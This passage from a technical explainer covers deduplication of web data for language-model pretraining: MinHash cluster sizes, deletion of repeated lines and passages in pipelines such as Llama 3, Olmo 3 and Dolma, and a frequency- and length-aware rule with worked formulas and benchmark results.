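| Pages in cluster | Times repeated | Share of all training data | Share from the selected subset |
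|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20.0% | 29% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 18.7% | 50% |
| 6–10 | 5 | 8.1% | 63% |
| 11–100 | 5 | 10.3% | 66% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.3% | 69% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0.007% | 58% |

The last column shows the same pattern as FineWeb2. The share was lowest for pages with no copies, rose with cluster size, and fell again above 1,000. This comparison assumes that the developers did not give the selected subset extra weight in only some groups.

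The largest clusters were mostly templates, yet more than half of their text came from the selected subset. Legal boilerplate is written in complete, well-formatted sentences, so a quality filter may keep it, much as jusText keeps a long licence. Filtering rates therefore indicate the amount of junk more reliably than the amount of boilerplate.

Penedo and colleagues criticize these weights, which come from an earlier dataset called TxT360, for favouring the most copied pages. They also point out that the same cluster sizes mean something different in a smaller dataset. The first criticism matters little because the largest clusters supplied about 900 million of roughly 12 trillion tokens. A disclaimer repeated ten times also appears far less often than it does on the web, where it has a thousand or more copies.

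Cluster sizes also depend on the MinHash settings. K2-V2 compared runs of 13 words, while FineWeb used runs of five. If two templated pages of 330 words differ in ten words spread through the text, their similarity is about 0.73 with five-word runs but only 0.42 with 13-word runs. FineWeb's method would match them about 70% of the time, while K2-V2's might count both as unique. The pages with "no copies" may therefore include templated pages with many changed fields.

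Evidence that the weights improve models is limited. LLM360's *TxT360* reports that the weighted dataset outperformed FineWeb on several measures, but the two datasets also differ in their sources and filters. In *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, hankcs asked for a comparison with the *DataComp-LM* dataset. The developers replied that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on TxT360 had scored close to random guessing on the MMLU exam questions. A model trained on the *DataComp-LM* data had scored about 36 after about 800 billion tokens. That dataset produced the better score despite its advertising cluster of nearly a million pages, presumably because its strict quality filter mattered more.

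### Copies over time and copies across sites

A cluster of 60 pages could be one guide that Common Crawl captured in 60 snapshots, or one disclaimer on 60 sites in a single snapshot. The repeated captures suggest that somebody found the guide worth keeping online, while the disclaimer may be on all those sites only because it came with their software. MinHash gives both clusters the same size, so any weight based on size alone would be the same for both.

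There is stronger experimental evidence that copies over time are a sign of quality than that very large clusters are boilerplate. In FineWeb, pages from 2013 that matched something in a later snapshot were better training text than the rest, and removing later captures from the same address made models worse. *K2-V2* likewise recommends the number of years a page persists as a simple signal of quality. The evidence that very large clusters are boilerplate comes mostly from reading the pages in them and from FineWeb2's filtering rates. Nobody has published a test that separates copies over time from copies across websites, though a dataset could easily record the number of snapshots and the number of websites in each cluster. Researchers could then train models on clusters of equal size that differ only in whether their copies come from many snapshots or many websites.

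A page's weight applies to everything on it, even when that weight is right for the main text. If Pike & Daughter's guide to descaling is worth repeating ten times, the shop's cookie notice is repeated ten times too, unless extraction has removed it. *Olmo 3* (2025) therefore adds a third stage, after exact matching and MinHash, that removes repeated passages within the remaining pages.

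## Removing repeated lines and passages inside pages

Suppose Pike & Daughter publishes an 800-word article on descaling kettles and a florist publishes one of the same length on keeping roses fresh. Both articles are unique, but their pages include the same 20-word cookie notice. Each page has 816 five-word runs, and the two share only the 16 in the notice, so their similarity is about 1%. MinHash flags pages that share most of their runs, so both pages stay in the dataset, notice included.

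Some recent pipelines deduplicate only by comparing whole documents. The one in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) looks for exact copies, uses MinHash to find possible near-duplicates, and then checks these by edit distance. In such a pipeline, only extraction or filtering could remove a notice repeated across otherwise different pages.

Other developers delete repeated lines or passages and keep the rest of the page. Because they work on ordinary web pages, this removes boilerplate but also quotations and other passages that people had good reason to repeat.

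### Deleting repeated lines

ccNet, a pipeline from 2019, compares paragraphs. As Perone (2023) explains in a blog post, it converts each paragraph to lower case, replaces the digits with a placeholder, strips the punctuation and hashes the result. "Price: £34.99" and "Price: £29.99" therefore count as the same paragraph. The method removes many menus, cookie warnings and contact details. It also removes English boilerplate from pages in other languages, which makes it easier to identify the language of what is left.

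Soldaini and colleagues used exact matching to delete a further 18.7% of paragraphs from Dolma. They give the example of the byline under all of an author's articles, which is boilerplate but also lets a model learn who wrote them. They ran this step last because deleting paragraphs can interfere with other steps that analyse a page's content.

Deleting paragraphs can also leave text that no longer makes sense. *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between variety and coherence. The model's developers found that variety mattered more, but they stopped at a deletion ratio of 30% because further deletion added little variety.

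According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), to prepare web data for these models, Meta first kept only the latest version of the page at each web address and removed near-duplicate pages across the whole dataset. It then divided the pages into groups of 30 million and removed every line that occurred more than six times in a group.

Suppose a dataset has three billion pages, divided into 100 groups. A line on 300 pages occurs about three times in each group, so most of its copies stay. A line on 3,000 pages occurs about 30 times in each group, so it disappears completely if the rule deletes every copy and not just those after the sixth.

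Meta's researchers read samples of the deleted lines and found leftover menus and cookie warnings, but also good text that was common. They kept the rule because models trained on the resulting data did much better in their tests, though they give no figures.

This seems to conflict with FineWeb's results, where deleting all but one copy of every line made models worse. But FineWeb still contained many captures of the same page from different snapshots, so that method would have emptied all but one capture of each page. Meta had already removed repeat captures, so most of the lines it deleted were probably shared by different pages. It also set a threshold that kept lines with only a few copies.

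*LP Data Pipeline* (2024) points out that larger groups catch more repeated lines but take more computation to process. It groups pages by website instead. This should work well for a menu repeated across a shop's 40 pages, which would probably stay below the threshold if the pages were spread over 100 random groups. But grouping by website would miss a disclaimer that appears on one page of each of 10,000 websites.

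### Three stages in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* describes open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. The models' web data came from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, and 38.7 billion documents remained after filtering. The developers then removed duplicates in three stages.

| Stage | What it removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching of whole documents | 67% of documents | 12.8 billion |
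| MinHash | 23% of documents | 9.8 billion |
| Suffix arrays | 14% of the text | 9.7 billion |

The first stage ran within each snapshot and then across all of them. In the second stage, the developers split the documents into 32 shards of about equal size and compared documents only within each shard. They checked most possible matches directly and kept the most recent document from each cluster. If near-duplicates were spread randomly across the shards, up to 32 copies of a page could remain.

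The third stage targeted boilerplate. It used suffix arrays to find passages of at least 500 bytes (about 500 characters in English) that occurred more than once in a shard. It removed hardly any whole documents but shortened many, by about 600 bytes per document on average.

The minimum length is more than twice the 50 tokens that Lee and colleagues required. Nothing on the kettle page is long enough, since even the menu and the cookie notice together total only about 150 characters. This stage would remove a long set of delivery terms or a legal footer. An earlier filter removes some shorter boilerplate by deleting lines that contain phrases such as "items in cart".

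Cutting passages out of a page can leave broken sentences. The *Suffix Array Substring* page of text-dedup quotes advice from the original suffix-array software's developers, who suggest deleting every copy of a repeated passage. Their example shows how this could turn a sentence about Alice going to a store into "Alice wantedstore". They found that such breaks did no harm in practice because the method removed relatively little text.

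The Olmo 3 developers added a rule for text left between two deleted passages. If a stretch of text begins and ends with repeated passages, and such passages make up at least 80% of it, the whole stretch goes. Suppose a shop's footer has 600 bytes of delivery terms, a 60-byte line with this week's dispatch date, and 700 bytes of returns policy. Only the date is unique to the page:

```
repeated share = (600 + 700) / (600 + 60 + 700) = 96%
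```

The rule also deletes the date, which is probably for the best. If the middle part were a 400-byte customer review, the repeated share would be 76% and the rule would keep the review. With a 300-byte review, the share would be 81%, so the rule would delete the review even though it was the only original text there.

*Olmo 3* gives two accounts of how many copies of a repeated passage remain. The main text says that the third stage used 57 shards and kept at least one copy of each passage. The appendix says that it used 56 shards and removed all occurrences of the repeated sequences. A boilerplate footer found in every shard would still have about 57 copies if each shard kept one, but none if the stage deleted every occurrence.

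*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes two alternatives to cutting out repeated passages. One drops the whole page if repeated passages make up too much of it. The other, masking, keeps the text unchanged but excludes the repeated passages from the training loss. The model still receives a repeated cookie notice as context but is not trained to predict it. Masking avoids the fragments that cutting can leave, but the masked text still takes computing time to process.

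After deduplication, the Olmo 3 developers chose how many times to repeat each page, up to seven, based on its topic and a quality score. In one example, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the top 5% seven times. They considered the original number of copies a weak sign of quality and deliberately discarded this information. Because they had already removed long repeated passages, repeating a good article seven times copies less boilerplate with it.

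### Repeated text that remains after MinHash

Many pipelines apply the same rule to a line with three copies as to one with three million. *FLUX* and Dolma, for example, find repeated paragraphs with a Bloom filter, a compact record of text that has already occurred. The filter shows whether a paragraph is new but does not count copies. In August 2026, researchers at Tencent published a method that counts the copies before setting how many to keep (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*).

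They first measured how much repetition MinHash leaves behind. After removing near-duplicate pages across a whole dataset, they split the remaining text into lines, and separately into sentences, and counted how often each line or sentence occurred. They replaced numbers with placeholders, so lines that differed only in a price or date counted as copies. The third row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

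| Copies in the dataset | Share of text, split into lines | Share of text, split into sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2–4 | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5–20 | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 | 11.1% | 16.7% |

So nearly half the text was in lines that occurred more than once, even though the near-duplicate pages had gone.

Wang and colleagues then read samples and found that the most frequent text was mainly boilerplate, such as page templates, menus, copyright and licence notices, advertisements and automatic messages. Text with few copies was more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations, reposted passages and text shared by different versions of a document. At similar frequencies, long repeated passages were more often templates, disclaimers or large copied sections, while short ones included titles and common phrases that people might write independently. The researchers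 do not report how many samples they read or what share of each group was boilerplate.

They concluded that a good rule should keep most copies of rare repeats, delete more as the number of copies rises, and be stricter with long passages.

### A formula from random sharding

The formula comes from an accidental effect of splitting a dataset into shards. Suppose a program distributes the copies of a passage at random over *N* shards and searches each shard separately. If a shard contains two or more copies, the program deletes them all. A copy that is alone in its shard looks unique, so it stays.

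For any given copy, each of the other copies has a probability of 1 − 1/*N* of being in a different shard. If the passage has *C* copies in total, the given copy stays only if all the other *C* − 1 are elsewhere, which has a probability of (1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1). Multiplying by the number of copies gives the average number that stay:

```
g = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)
```

If a passage has two copies, deduplication usually keeps both because they seldom end up in the same shard. It removes every copy of a passage that appears thousands of times, since every shard almost always contains several.

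Wang and colleagues keep this formula but drop the shards. Their program counts copies across the whole dataset, so *N* now sets how strict the rule is and no longer has to be a whole number. They chose 100/3, which makes 1 − 1/*N* equal to 0.97.

They then adjust the result for the passage's length in characters, *L*:

```
length factor  = 1 − L/512, or 0 if L is over 512
copies to keep = 1 + (g − 1) × length factor, rounded up
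```

For a passage with 33 copies, *g* is 33 × 0.97^32, or 12.45. The number of copies to keep at three lengths is then

```
0 characters:    1 + 11.45 × 1    = 12.45, rounded up to 13
256 characters:  1 + 11.45 × 0.5  =  6.73, rounded up to 7
512 characters:  1 + 11.45 × 0    =  1
```

The first is a limiting case, because the method normally joins pieces of text shorter than 32 characters to the text that follows. If the passage were 32 characters long, 12 copies would remain.

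The table shows how the result changes with the number of copies.

| Copies | *g* | Kept at 0 characters | Kept at 256 characters | Kept at 512 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.60 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 33 | 12.45 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.90 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of copies kept is highest for passages that originally appear about 33 times, and then falls. Passages of any length that appear 170 times or more are cut to one copy. A sentence that appears on 1,000 pages therefore ends up with fewer copies than one that appears on ten, which makes sense if very common text is mostly boilerplate.

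Not all pipelines delete every copy they find in a shard. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a dataset made from FineWeb by removing repeated passages within each shard, except for the first copy. Under that rule, a very common passage would keep one copy in each shard where it appears, so more copies of it would remain than of a rare passage. The formula therefore describes pipelines like this one poorly. The rule may still be a good one, but the evidence for that has to come from models trained on the resulting data.

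### Why a common notice can survive

The formula sets how many copies of a passage to keep. The program lists the copies in order of document number, keeps the first ones up to that target and marks the rest. Within each page, it then deletes a marked stretch only if the stretch is at least 100 characters long, to avoid leaving many small gaps in the text.

Suppose the 60-character notice "We use cookies to give you the best experience on this site." appears on 100,000 pages. The formula keeps one copy and marks the other 99,999. If the notice sits between a unique headline and a unique opening paragraph on every page, each marked stretch is only 60 characters long, which is too short to remove, so all 100,000 copies remain.

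The program does delete the notice where it is next to other boilerplate. Pike & Daughter's menu has 52 characters, so if the program has marked the menu as well, the two together have 112 characters and it deletes both. The shop's own cookie notice has two sentences of 37 and 63 characters, just enough for the program to delete it even where it stands alone. The method is therefore better at removing blocks of boilerplate than single lines, although single lines such as short notices can have the most copies.

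Treating all numbers as the same can also delete facts that appear nowhere else. A sentence like "The population was 1,204 at the last census" could appear on thousands of pages about different villages, each with its own figure, and the program would count these sentences as copies of one another. It would keep such a sentence if it stood alone, but it could remove a longer block of similar statistics. The researchers switched this step off for program code, where changing a number can change what the code does.

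### Results for a 30-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues tested the method on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. They made several versions of the dataset and trained a model on each for 295 billion tokens. The model, Hy-MT2-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token, as its name indicates. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

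| Deduplication | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| MinHash on whole pages | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each repeated passage | 800 billion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays within shards | 937 billion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 905 billion | 52.90 |
| The new rule alone | not reported | 52.92 |

"None" means no deduplication beyond FineWeb's own, which removed copies only within each snapshot. The second row therefore mainly shows the effect of removing copies across snapshots. This cut the dataset by 84% without improving the model, much as FineWeb's researchers had found.

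All four methods that removed text inside pages beat both versions that did not, though their gains over the original dataset were only 0.25 to 1.03 points.

The new rule leads suffix arrays by only 0.11 points with MinHash and 0.13 without, which is too little to be good evidence that it works better. One extra point on a single benchmark raises the average by 0.125, and the two versions of the new rule differed by 2.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues report one result for each method and don't estimate how much repeated runs would vary. They tested the models every 2,000 training steps and found that both versions of the new rule stayed near the top late in training. This makes a lucky final score less likely, but successive tests of one model are not independent.

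They also considered values of *N* from 20 to 100 before choosing 100/3. If they chose it using scores on the same benchmarks, the comparison slightly favours their method.

The comparison with keeping one copy is more informative because both methods split the text and count copies in the same way. The new rule scored 0.76 points higher. Almost two thirds of that lead comes from one benchmark, Natural Questions, which asks factual questions. The model trained on one copy of each passage scored 24.3% on it, lower than the 25.9% for the original dataset. The model trained with the new rule and MinHash scored 28.1%. Perhaps a model needs to see a fact several times to recall it, and keeping one copy removes too many of those repetitions. The difference could also be due to chance, since only one model was trained per method.

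Even the smallest version of the dataset had more than twice as much text as each model was trained on, so no model needed a second pass through its data. A longer run could favour the methods that keep more text. The test does cover very common boilerplate. The model without further deduplication trained on about 5% of its dataset, so a line with 100,000 copies would still have appeared nearly 5,000 times in training.

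A second experiment used 562 billion tokens of web pages that contain program code. The new rule removed 11% of the text and raised the average score on five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40, improving all five. This is a much larger gain than on FineWeb-Edu. But the only comparison was with the same pages without further deduplication, so suffix arrays or a simple limit on copies might have done just as well.

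### Effects on memorization

Wang and colleagues did not measure memorization. Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages made a model copy far less of its training data, but that result may not apply to a rule that deliberately keeps some copies. A short passage that keeps a dozen copies is more likely to be memorized than one that keeps a single copy. The risk of memorization would hardly change for the 60-character notice that survives on every page where it stands alone.

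The method also handles slightly different copies poorly, because it treats each wording as a separate passage unless only the numbers differ. Suppose a 256-character disclaimer circulates in 100 wordings with 33 copies each. The method would keep seven copies of each wording, or 700 of the 3,300 copies. If all 3,300 had the same wording, it would keep only one. Shilov and colleagues found that altered copies also increase memorization, so a model could still learn much of such a disclaimer from the remaining 700.
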